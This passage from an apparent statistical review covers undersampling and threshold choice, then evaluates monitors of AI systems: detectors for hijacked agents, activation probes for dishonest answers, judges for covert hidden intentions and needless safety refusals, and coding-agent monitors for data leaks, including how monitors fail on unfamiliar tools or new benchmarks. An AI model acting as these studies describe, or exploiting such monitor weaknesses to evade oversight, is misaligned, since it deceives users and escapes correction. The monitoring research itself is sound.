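Toxicologists often undersample because most chemicals in a screening library are inactive. In *High-Throughput Chemical Screening and Structure-Based Models to Predict hERG Inhibition*, Krishna, Borrel and colleagues (2022) looked for chemicals that block hERG, a potassium channel that helps control the rhythm of the heart. Only 549 of 7,147 chemicals (7.7%) were reliable blockers. The researchers set aside 15% of the data for testing. From the rest, they kept all 467 active chemicals and drew 1,556 inactive ones. They described this mix as 25% active, although these numbers give 23%. They drew the inactive chemicals five times and averaged the results. If the draws were independent, about 80% of the inactive training chemicals appeared in at least one, so the five models together used much more of the data than a single model would have.

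The random forests had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.66 in cross-validation and 0.56 on the test set. A difference in prevalence, which affects the MCC, could explain this drop without overfitting. The reported cross-validation accuracies suggest that the researchers calculated the 0.66 on the undersampled data, while the test set had the original proportion of active chemicals. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.93 has an MCC of 0.65 when 23% of chemicals are active and 0.52 when 7.7% are.

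The paper doesn't describe a model trained on all the inactive chemicals, at any threshold, so its results cannot show whether undersampling helped. Its headline balanced accuracy of 92.6% probably comes from a second data set, which Krishna and colleagues did not undersample. They had raised the share of active chemicals in that set to 24% by adding more from another database.

Borrel and Rudel (2022), in *Cheminformatics analysis of chemicals that increase estrogen and progesterone synthesis*, give a more direct comparison. About 10.7% of their chemicals increased production of the oestrogen estradiol, and 10.3% increased progesterone. For random forests and neural networks, they kept all the data and used GHOST, a procedure that searches for a better threshold than 0.5, reaching a balanced accuracy of about 0.8 on external data. They also tried undersampling and write that it performed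 similarly. The theory predicts this when each model has its own threshold, but they do not report the undersampling results, so readers can't check how close the two methods were.

A clearer advantage of undersampling is that it reduces computation. The intensive-care data on low blood sugar had about 3.66 million measurements. Keeping equal numbers of positives and negatives reduced them to about 135,000, or 3.7%, and the random forest's AUROC still rose. If training on all the data is too slow, a researcher can undersample, correct the probabilities and lose little, provided that many positives remain.

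### Model type and number of positives

Across the experiments, training on equal classes usually produced probabilities that were much too high, by close to the expected amount for most models. Logistic regression consistently ranked cases no better after undersampling. Where researchers gave a properly trained comparison model a suitable threshold, as in the ovarian cancer study, the gain in sensitivity from undersampling disappeared.

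Support vector machines and random forests are the main exceptions, since undersampling sometimes improved how they ranked cases. Random forests probably benefit because, when positives are very rare, most trees give most cases a probability of zero. Many positives and negatives then tie at the bottom of the ranking, and undersampling spreads them out. Using more trees, or larger final groups within each tree, might do the same without deleting data. None of these studies compared undersampling with those alternatives, so their results don't establish that it is the best way to improve a forest's ranking.

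The number of positives matters because it sets the size of the balanced training set. The neural network for self-reported diabetes, with about 35,000 positives, lost only 0.01 of AUROC, while the logistic model for cardiovascular death, with fewer than 200, lost 0.08. Both vulnerability detectors stopped finding any vulnerable functions on three data sets with fewer than 50 positives for training. On a fourth data set with so few positives, from the image library LibPNG, CodeBERT still found 25% of the vulnerable functions and GraphCodeBERT 75%. A company with 100 known unsafe sessions would have only 200 training sessions after balancing the classes, which is closer to the cases where undersampling did the most damage than to those where it was harmless.

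## How many majority cases to keep

A company that balances its classes around 100 known unsafe sessions trains on 200 sessions and discards 99,800 safe ones. This shifts the classifier's scores, which is harmless because the company can undo the shift by moving the threshold. But no later correction can restore the information about safe behaviour in the discarded sessions. The amount of information lost depends mostly on how many safe sessions the company keeps for each unsafe one.

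### Diminishing returns from extra negatives

Suppose a model has to estimate how far apart the two classes are on some measurement, such as the number of files an agent opens. It has n positives and r negatives for each positive, and the measurement has variance σ² in both classes. The mean of the positives then has variance σ²/n and the mean of the negatives has variance σ²/(rn). The errors in the two means are independent, so their variances add:

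variance of the difference = (σ² / n) × (1 + 1/r)

With 100 positives, the formula gives:

| Negatives per positive (r) | 1 + 1/r | Positives needed for the same precision with equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 167 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 198 |
| No limit | 1 | 200 |

Adding unlimited negatives therefore helps at most as much as doubling the positives, and five negatives per positive already provide most of that benefit. Epidemiologists know this result from case-control studies, which compare patients who have a disease with controls who don't. They often recruit no more than four or five controls per patient.

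The agent company could keep ten safe sessions for each unsafe one and train on 1,100 sessions, about 1% of its data. The variance would be only 10% higher than with all the data, whereas equal class sizes would double it. If cases cost money to collect or label, the best ratio depends on how much a case in each class costs. When a positive costs C times as much as a negative, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at r = √C, so if a positive costs 100 times as much, the best ratio is again ten negatives per positive.

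Simulations by Wheat and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained fault detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 cases and found that adding healthy examples usually made no significant difference, while the number of faulty examples largely determined which detector did best. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, the best detectors did not use the labels and instead flagged cases far from their neighbours. Detectors trained on the labels improved greatly once there were around 30 to 50 faulty examples. However, faults made up at most 20% of any training set, so there were always at least four healthy examples per faulty one. At r = 4 the variance is 1.25 times its minimum, so adding healthy examples could reduce it by only a fifth at most.

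### When ten negatives per positive are too few

The formula assumes that both classes have the same variance. If the variance of the negatives is k times that of the positives, the factor becomes 1 + k/r. Safe sessions include everything customers ordinarily do with an agent, so they may well vary more than a small set of similar attacks. With k = 5, the company would need 50 safe sessions per unsafe one to bring the factor down to 1.1.

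A mean also gives little information about rare kinds of negatives. Suppose 0.1% of the safe sessions, or about 100, involve legitimate security testing, which looks much like an attack. A random sample of 1,000 safe sessions has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 has a 90% chance. A detector trained on a sample with no security tests might flag every one it sees later. Security tests are hard negatives, meaning negatives that closely resemble positives, and random undersampling deletes hard negatives at the same rate as all the others.

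Setting a threshold for a low FPR requires even more negatives, because the threshold depends on the few safe sessions with the highest scores. If the company puts the threshold just above the highest score among 100 held-out safe sessions, about 1% of new safe sessions will exceed it on average. The company can't tell from those 100 sessions how much higher the threshold must be for an FPR of 0.1%.

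The sessions dropped from training can help estimate the detector's FPR. If the company trains on 1,000 safe sessions, it can run the finished detector on the other 98,900. About 99 of them would score above a threshold with an FPR of 0.1%, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate of that rate. Scoring a session usually takes much less computation than training on it, so a company that undersamples to save computation has little reason not to score them. It should still set some of them aside for the final test.

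### Class weights instead of deletion

Developers who want balanced classes can weight the cases instead of deleting any. Training minimises a loss, which is the total penalty for wrong predictions across all cases. A class-weighted loss multiplies the penalty for each positive, usually by the number of negatives per positive. In the example, each unsafe session would count 999 times. For logistic regression, this shifts the log-odds by as much as undersampling to equal classes would, but every safe session still contributes to the fit, so the variance factor is close to 1 instead of 2.

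Weighting does not reduce computation, and a flexible model may fit a few heavily weighted positives too closely. Weighting also has little effect on some algorithms, such as the fully grown random forests in Liu's experiments. If logistic regression has the right form for the data, training without weights and moving the threshold is at least as precise as weighting in large samples.

Developers can also combine the two methods. A company that keeps 1,000 of its 99,900 safe sessions can give each a weight of 0.1, so that the classes count equally. A weight of 99.9 would instead restore the original class mix, and the scores would need no correction for undersampling. Neither weight recovers the information in the deleted sessions.

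### Many dimensions and few positives

The loss from undersampling is greatest when each case has many measurements and there are few positives. Suppose that each case consists of d independent measurements with variance 1, and that the class means are a distance Δ apart. A simple classifier scores each case by its position along the line between the two estimated means. Each measurement adds an error of variance (1 + 1/r)/n to the direction of that line, so the total error grows with d. If the measurements are normally distributed, then approximately

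AUROC = Φ( Δ² / √(2 × [Δ² + d(1 + 1/r)/n]) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 100 and Δ = 3, this gives:

| Positives | AUROC with equal classes | AUROC with unlimited negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.005 |

Training on five positives and unlimited negatives works as well as training on ten positives and ten negatives. With 100 positives, both classifiers are close to the best possible AUROC of 0.983, and extra negatives hardly matter.

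High dimensionality also affects where a classifier puts its boundary. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analysed support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, to the nearest training cases. With enough dimensions, some boundary nearly always separates the training classes perfectly, even when the underlying classes overlap. The classifier finds a direction in which chance differences between the training cases push the overlapping ones out to the edge of the margin. New cases do not share those differences, so the classes still overlap when the classifier is applied to them.

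This overfitting is worse for the minority class. The classifier can remove only a limited amount of overlap by fitting chance patterns, and moving a few minority cases uses less of that capacity than moving many majority cases, so it places the boundary too close to the true centre of the minority class. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 dimensions and 15% positives, training pushed more than half of the positives' distribution to the margin. As positives become rarer, the share of new positives that the classifier misses approaches 100%.

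The usual remedy is margin rebalancing, which requires a wider margin on the minority side. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for separable data, this changes only the classifier's intercept, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves AUROC the same. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) derives nearly optimal settings for two adjustments to the training loss and finds that both reduce the error caused by imbalance without discarding data.

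Lyu and colleagues also identify when moving the boundary is enough. Let s be the squared distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them. Their conditions, which they state as powers of the dimension, amount to comparing s with the number of dimensions per positive:

- If there are far fewer than s dimensions per positive, the classifier works without adjustment.
- If the number is well above s but well below s², the classifier misses nearly all positives unless the boundary moves.
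- If the number is far above s², no position of the boundary does better than chance.

These conditions don't depend on the number of negatives. Extra negatives can improve a detector by about as much as doubling the positives would, but they can't make up for having far too few positives. The proofs assume two normally distributed classes with the same spherical spread. Lyu and colleagues also found the predicted pattern of training scores in gene-activity, image and text data, which suggests that the explanation of overfitting applies more widely.

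### When a balanced training set is best

In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) calculated how the performance of a linear support vector machine depends on the ratio of the two classes in its training data. They assumed that the classes have the same covariance, and that the numbers of cases and dimensions are both large and in a fixed proportion. Under these assumptions, balanced accuracy is highest when the training classes are the same size, but AUROC is highest at a different ratio.

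The difference comes from the threshold. The paper's balanced accuracy uses the classifier's built-in threshold, which depends on the intercept, and imbalance affects the intercept more than anything else. AUROC covers all thresholds, so the intercept doesn't affect it. The result supports balanced training for users who have to accept the built-in threshold, but is much less relevant to users who can choose their own. How much imbalance harms performance also depends on how wide a margin the developer asks for. With a very wide margin, the classifier performs close to chance unless the classes are nearly equal in size.

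The same paper compares ways of making the classes equal in size, which range from only deleting negatives (full undersampling) to only copying positives. Copying positives is equivalent to weighting the loss. For the agent data, a mixture halfway between the two would keep 50,000 safe sessions and count each unsafe one 500 times. In the cases the researchers calculated, full undersampling was never best. Copying alone did best under mild imbalance, and a mixture did best under severe imbalance. The researchers expect the best mixture to vary with the size of the data set, the similarity of the classes and the margin, so the theory doesn't give a general ratio.

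Experiments have not settled on a best ratio. *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) found that adding positives until they were 70% to 80% as numerous as the negatives often gave better accuracy than full balance. It also notes that other studies found different optimal ratios. The 2022 study added positives and deleted no negatives, so its figures are not a guide to undersampling.

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, prove a bound on the error from undersampling that covers many kinds of model. They assume that the goal is to predict well in a population with equal classes, that the loss is never larger than some number b, and that the set of models considered includes the best possible one. With N₁ positives and K negatives kept, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

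excess loss ≤ 4R + 12b × |K/(K + N₁) − 1/2| + [4√(2 ln(1/δ)) + 12] × b / √(K + N₁)

The excess loss is how much the expected loss exceeds that of the best model. R measures how easily the models can fit random noise in K + N₁ cases, so it is larger for more flexible models and smaller for larger samples. The middle term is zero when the kept classes are equal in size, and the last term accounts for chance variation.

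When undersampling leaves the classes equal in size, the bound shrinks at the rate expected from 2N₁ cases drawn from a balanced population. The bound for copying positives shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, because the number of positives limits both methods. Xia and Klusowski therefore recommend undersampling when computation is limited and copying positives when data are scarce, since undersampling discards information.

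The bound is too loose for choosing a ratio for a small data set. With 100 sessions of each class and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 1.5b, more than the largest possible loss. The middle term also penalises keeping ten negatives per positive, but only because the target population has equally sized classes. Weighting each negative by 0.1 would correct that mismatch without deleting any negatives.

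One of their results compares error bounds for rebalancing and for training on all the data and correcting the probabilities afterwards. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the second method's bound is larger by a factor of about 1/√π, or 32 at a prevalence of 0.1%. But these are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much closer. In logistic regression with the right form, deleting negatives makes the estimated weights less precise, so the bounds rank the two methods in the wrong order.

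### Probes trained on one to ten positives

Developers of monitors for AI systems may have only a handful of real examples of the behaviour they fear but a huge supply of ordinary behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help by training activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input.

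The first task was to detect spam among emails read by the model Gemma-2-9b. The second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a test in which the model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a false answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the model appeared to know the truth, so that the probes would detect dishonesty and not ignorance. They trained each probe either with equal numbers of positives and negatives or with all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They repeated this with ten random shuffles of the data.

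The table gives the average change relative to using all the negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Sensitivity is measured at an FPR of 1%.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Sensitivity, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Sensitivity, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
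| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On the first two tasks, the AUROC gain nearly disappeared with more positives, as it does in the calculated example. The gain in sensitivity for dishonest answers persisted, possibly because a low FPR depends on the unusual negatives that a small sample misses. On text messages, the results were mixed when there were few positives and worse when there were many. All the additional negatives were emails, so the probes may have learned more about ordinary email than about what distinguishes spam in general.

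The linear probes and the sparse-autoencoder probes, which use simpler features extracted from internal states, were trained with a class-weighted loss. With ten spam emails, each one counted as much as 175 ordinary emails. For these probes, the experiment compared weighting the classes with deleting negatives, and weighting did better when positives were scarce. The experiment does not show that unweighted training works well on very unequal classes. Attention probes, which learn how much to emphasize each word or word fragment, had lower AUROC when trained with all the negatives. The paper lists no class weights for them, which could be part of the reason.

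The test sets were half positive, which does not bias AUROC or sensitivity at a fixed FPR. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, at least ten in eleven flags would be false at an FPR of 1%. The gains may also be somewhat overstated because they average over the five best probes, and a developer with three positives could not know in advance which probes those would be.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to increase the number of positives by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asking it to write more. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives in this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and sensitivity by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails did. Performance generally got worse when they multiplied the positives by 10 or 20, especially if they started with very few, although the probes based on sparse autoencoders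 continued to improve. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini.

In a separate test on models from the Qwen3 family, probes on larger models often needed fewer positives, though not in every case.

Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success on it does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment. Synthetic examples could also be harder to trust for these forms of misalignment. If only the misaligned model can produce realistic examples of its misconduct, developers would have no easy way to check that those examples are accurate or varied enough.

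## Detectors of rare unsafe behaviour in AI systems

Published scores for monitors of AI agents mostly come from test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that none varied the share of attacks in the test set. Seven gave no measure that covers all thresholds, and six included no test on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues also trained several detectors of hijacked agents to find out what such evaluations leave out.

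### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

One detector, a logistic regression, scores each session by how often the agent called each tool and by ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUROC on the AgentDrift sessions is 0.879. At a threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data, it flags 77% of the attacks in the test set and 19% of the other sessions.

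If 2% of sessions were attacks, 1,000 sessions would include 20 attacks. The detector would flag 203 sessions, of which about 15 would be attacks, so its PPV would be 7.6%, with 12 false alarms for each attack found. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the PPV would be 0.4%.

The neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls has an AUROC of 0.936, only slightly higher than the other detector's, but its PPV at a 2% attack rate is 0.238, about three times as high. Part of this difference comes from where the two thresholds happened to be set. The network flags only 4.5% of the negatives, but it finds 68% of the attacks, compared with 77% for the other detector.

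### Which negatives the test contains

The logistic regression's false-positive rate of 19% is an average over two kinds of session. It flags 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives, which made up 27% of the negatives in the test set. If h is the share of hard negatives, then

FPR = h × (FPR on hard negatives) + (1 − h) × (FPR on ordinary negatives)

The share of hard negatives doesn't affect sensitivity, but it changes PPV considerably:

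| Hard negatives among all negatives | FPR | PPV at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 5% | 13.1% | 0.107 |
| 27% (the test set) | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| 100% | 38.7% | 0.039 |

The mix of negatives can change this detector's PPV at most threefold, whereas a fall in prevalence from 2% to 0.1% cuts it nineteenfold. Abbasi and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of the mix when they conclude that it matters as much to PPV as prevalence does. Still, a threefold difference is large enough that a PPV means little unless the researchers describe their negatives.

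The detector flags 22% of failed attacks, the sessions in which someone planted instructions but the agent did not follow them. These flags are false alarms if the team is looking only for hijacked agents, but they are useful to a team that also wants to know who is attacking it.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, also reports false alarms by type of negative. He tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens people's messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The same calculation applies to this service, although it does not monitor AI behaviour. It flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that he had made by removing the harmful element from harmful ones, and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of 358 other harmless messages, such as everyday conversation and warnings about scams.

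Across all languages, the service flagged 91% of the harmful messages. At a prevalence of 1%, its PPV would be about 14% if all harmless messages resembled the first type and about 42% if they all resembled the second. A company hired by the vendor paid for the study, although Tuzhykov states that the vendor had no editorial control.

### Published results at lower prevalence

Several other studies from 2026 recalculate their results for a lower prevalence than in their test data. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied hidden intentions, their term for a language model's covert attempts to influence its user, such as promoting a product without saying so. They instructed two small models to produce ten kinds of hidden intention on certain topics, then asked larger models to judge the responses, half of which contained a hidden intention.

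As the judge, GPT-4.1 had an average sensitivity of 88% and an FPR of 10% when it was told which kind of behaviour to look for, and 80% and 19% when it was not. For one kind, needless refusals on grounds of safety, it had a precision of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 0.99 on the balanced data, even when told what to look for. This implies an FPR of about 22%, so at a prevalence of 5% the PPV would be only about 19%.

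Srivastav and colleagues conclude that newer and more capable judges do not solve the problem, but their results imply that GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4.1 at detecting a rare behaviour. When the judges were not given the kind of intention, GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 score on the balanced test set (0.75, compared with 0.77). At 5% prevalence, its sensitivity of 73% and FPR of 10% imply a PPV of 28%, so most of its flags would be false, but the PPV of GPT-4.1 would be only 18%. The F1 scores would then be about 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for GPT-4.1.

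Some of these false alarms may be correct. A response written to exclude one kind of hidden intention may contain another, and a judge looking for any kind would be right to flag it. The researchers acknowledge this problem but point out that it cannot explain the misses. The reasoning model o3, for example, missed 52% of the hidden intentions.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors detect sessions in which a coding agent departs from its task and does something harmful, such as leaking secret data. The best monitor, which uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge every step, flagged 95.4% of 108 harmful sessions and 5.6% of 108 clean ones. The paper calculates a PPV of 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates give a PPV of about 15%.

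The estimate at 1% is uncertain because the FPR of 5.6% comes from only six false alarms in 108 sessions. The exact 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 2% to 12%, which corresponds to PPVs from about 32% down to 8%. Sessions in the wider collection average 12.7 steps, so if errors at different steps were independent, an error rate of less than 0.5% per step would produce an FPR of 5.6% per session.

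*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the sequence will become unethical. At an assumed prevalence of 8%, the model Gemma3-27B had a PPV of 35% and missed 14% of the unethical sequences. GPT-5.4 had a PPV of 100% but missed 31%. The researchers required a PPV of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%, and none of the seven models with both figures listed met both requirements.

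GPT-5.4's PPV of 100% means that it raised no false alarms in the test. The benchmark has about 500 ethical sequences, so by the rule of three its FPR could still be as high as 0.6%. The table includes that bound and recalculates the other results at lower prevalences, assuming that the error rates do not change:

| Study and detector | PPV at the prevalence assumed above | PPV at 1% | PPV at 0.1% |
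|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues, logistic regression | 7.6% (at 2%) | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 without the kind of intention | 18% (at 5%) | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Felicia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 60% (at 8.1%) | 15% | 1.7% |
| *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B | 35% (at 8%) | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 | 100% (at 8%) | at least 54% | at least 10% |

To avoid reporting a PPV of 100% when a test produces no false alarms, Tuzhykov calculates the PPV from the lower limit of the interval for sensitivity and the upper limit of the interval for the FPR. For payment fraud in English, where the service flagged none of the harmless messages, this gives a PPV of at least 19.5% at 1% prevalence, 55.7% at 5% and 72.7% at 10%. For social engineering, where it flagged 4.3% of the harmless messages, the lower bounds are 8.3%, 32.1% and 49.9%. These bounds are cautious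 because sensitivity and the FPR are unlikely to both be at their worst limits. With the measured rates, the PPV for social engineering at 1% prevalence would be about 18%.

### Where the assumed rates come from

None of these five studies bases its prevalence on a count of unsafe behaviour by AI systems in ordinary use. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* comes closest, as an estimate of the share of real user queries that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* calls this figure only a proxy, because the rate of harmful requests can differ from the rate at which a model misbehaves.

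Felicia and colleagues use a rate of 8.1%, the share of harmful sessions in the test collection they built (639 of 7,935). They call this rate realistic, and conservative compared with failure rates of 24% to 82% in other benchmarks. But researchers design those benchmarks to test for unsafe behaviour, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary work.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that most of the ten kinds of hidden intention they study plausibly occur at low rates, but they did not try to measure those rates. They found all ten kinds in public models, using prompts chosen as likely to produce them. Tuzhykov's 1%, 5% and 10% are round figures for illustration. Abbasi and colleagues used a range of 1% to 10%, and the size of their test pool determined the lower end.

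These assumptions are harmless if readers treat them as examples. A company that thinks 0.1% of its sessions are unsafe should use the last column of the table. If it relied on the 60% PPV in *StepShield*, it would expect two false alarms for every three correct flags, but at that rate of unsafe sessions the error rates imply almost 60 false alarms for each correct flag.

### Flags that come too early

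Scoring a detector on whole sessions can also overstate its sensitivity. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor that searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns. It flagged 86% of the harmful sessions, but also 78% of the clean ones. On average, its first flag in a harmful session came five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

The researchers therefore measured how many of the detected harmful sessions received their first flag at the harmful step or within the next three steps. The share was 23% for the pattern monitor and 89% for GPT-4.1-mini. Multiplying by sensitivity gives the share of all harmful sessions first flagged in that window, which is 20% for the pattern monitor and 85% for GPT-4.1-mini.

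If analysts read whole sessions afterwards, an early flag may not matter, because they will find the harmful step anyway. Timing matters much more if the flag stops the agent. An early flag would then prevent the harm, but only by interrupting work that was still legitimate, and the pattern monitor would interrupt most clean sessions too.

### Tools that were not in the training data

All the PPVs above assume that error rates stay the same in use. Abbasi and colleagues tested one way these rates can change. Companies often give agents new tools, so a detector may have to classify calls to tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test sessions that use a tool also found in the benign training sessions. This differs from coverage in the sense of the share of cases that a classifier answers.

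They trained detectors on AgentDrift, which has 103 tools, and then hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. The thresholds stayed where the training data had put them:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
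| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| The same network, trained with some tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |

The network goes from best to worst of the first three detectors. With an FPR of 0.74, its PPV at a 2% attack rate could not exceed 2.7% even if it found every attack, barely above the 2% expected from choosing sessions at random. The decline is gradual, and at a coverage of 48% the logistic regression that uses tools had already lost its advantage over the one that doesn't.

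The cause is an input that did not occur in training. The network treats every unfamiliar tool as the same "unknown" tool, but no training session contained one, so the network never learned how to interpret it. In the logistic regression, a session with no known tools has a count of zero for each of them. When the researchers withheld all the tools of one domain, such as email or banking, these zeros together added 1.65 to 1.90 to the log-odds of an attack, multiplying the odds by five to seven.

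Hiding a random 20% of tool names during training solves most of the problem for the network, without worsening its performance when all the tools are familiar. This is an easy precaution for any detector that uses tool names. However, the experiment is an extreme case because AgentDrift's domains share no tools. A similar test on the recorded AgentDojo sessions did not consistently reverse the ranking of the two logistic regressions.

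### Thresholds and rankings on new data

A detector can keep ranking sessions well and still have a badly placed threshold. Abbasi and colleagues built another detector that converts the full text of each step into numbers, so it handles a new tool name like any other text. On familiar domains, it flagged 80% of the attacks and 0.1% of the negatives. On five domains withheld from training, its AUROC was still between 0.90 and 0.96, but its FPR rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% on three of them and its sensitivity fell to 62% and 35% on the other two. At a 2% attack rate, PPV would be at most 16% with an FPR of 10.6%, compared with 94% on the familiar domains.

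The detectors did worse when tested on a different benchmark. Those trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so most of them could learn the task.

They may have failed to transfer because each benchmark has features that reveal the label. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones, because of how a language model happened to generate the data. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark without learning how hijacked agents behave.

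AlignmentCheck, the monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal, did transfer. It was not trained on either benchmark, and Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with each of the two language models they tried. That figure may be slightly too high, because Meta, which released the monitor, had also evaluated it on AgentDojo.

The detector's FPR varied much more than the share of attacks it found. Run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found 88% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 87% in AgentDrift, but its FPR was 3.8% in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, the higher FPR lowers its PPV from 0.32 to 0.054. A company could not tell from these results which figure to expect on its own sessions.

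Abbasi and colleagues draw up a checklist for future evaluations:

- Report AUROC, average precision and PPV at stated attack rates, with intervals that use the full test set.
- Describe the negatives behind each PPV, and give the FPR for each kind of negative and the sensitivity for each kind of attack.
- Report tool coverage, and include a test with many new tools.
- Set thresholds without using the test data, and show how they perform on every test set.
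- Include a simple detector that looks only at wording, to reveal whether the benchmark is too easy.
- When a detector fails on a second benchmark, check whether it can learn that benchmark at all.
- Test released monitors in the same way, using the decision rule that comes with them.

The checklist would prevent most of the errors described here. The attack rates it suggests, 1% to 10%, are probably too high for many companies, and an evaluation could easily add a rate of 0.1%. But a PPV at 0.1% is useful only if the test has enough negatives to measure a very low FPR, and the main AgentDrift test had only 825 negatives.

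### Thresholds set by a false-alarm budget

A team can set a detector's threshold according to how many false alarms it can handle, instead of aiming for a certain sensitivity. It runs the detector on a large set of benign cases and chooses a threshold that flags only, for example, 1% of them. This requires no known positives and no estimate of prevalence, and when positives are rare it also fixes the workload.

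*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses this method to compare seven monitors for harmful requests to a language model. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. About 100 prompts lie above each threshold, so the true FPR for similar prompts should be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

This precision applies only to prompts like those in the pool. If a company sets its threshold on ordinary chat and then monitors system administrators, the FPR may be several times higher, as it was for the AgentDrift detectors in new domains. Karne repeated his analysis with thresholds set on a second collection of conversations, and his conclusions held, but he did not test how well the original thresholds would have worked on that collection.

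A team can reset a threshold on its own sessions without labelling them, by choosing the value that produces the number of flags it wants. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, aiming for the same flag rate as in the original test. The logistic regression's FPR fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the neural network's sensitivity dropped to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold restores the intended number of flags but does not change how the detector ranks sessions, so it cannot help when attacks no longer rank above ordinary sessions.

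### How Google DeepMind weights the errors

A third method is to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers did this for activation probes trained to recognise prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes therefore detect misuse by people rather than misconduct by the model. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data and gave the greatest weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts unrelated to cybersecurity.

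One miss can count for more than one false alarm even when the false-positive rate has the heavier weight, because attacks are rare. Minimising a × FPR + b × miss rate is the same as maximising the generalised Youden index described earlier, with R = a / b. One miss therefore counts as much as (b / a) × (1 − π) / π false alarms, where π is the proportion of prompts that are attacks. If a is ten times b and 0.1% of prompts are attacks, one miss still counts as much as about 100 false alarms. Developers can use this formula to check whether their weights match the harms they have in mind.

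The researchers also measured false alarms separately for ordinary prompts, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and long prompts from general traffic. Separate measurement is sensible because legitimate security work looks so much like an attack, and it shows which kind of user would suffer most from a lower threshold. Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, an important weakness that a single average would have hidden.

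### Two detectors in sequence

On the evidence available, no single detector in the table above would have a high PPV at 0.1% prevalence. A company can instead use the two-stage arrangement mentioned earlier, in which a detector that takes little compute screens every session, a more thorough one checks the sessions it flags, and people review only those flagged by both.

Suppose the first detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, like the detector in the running example. If their errors are independent within each class, the rates multiply:

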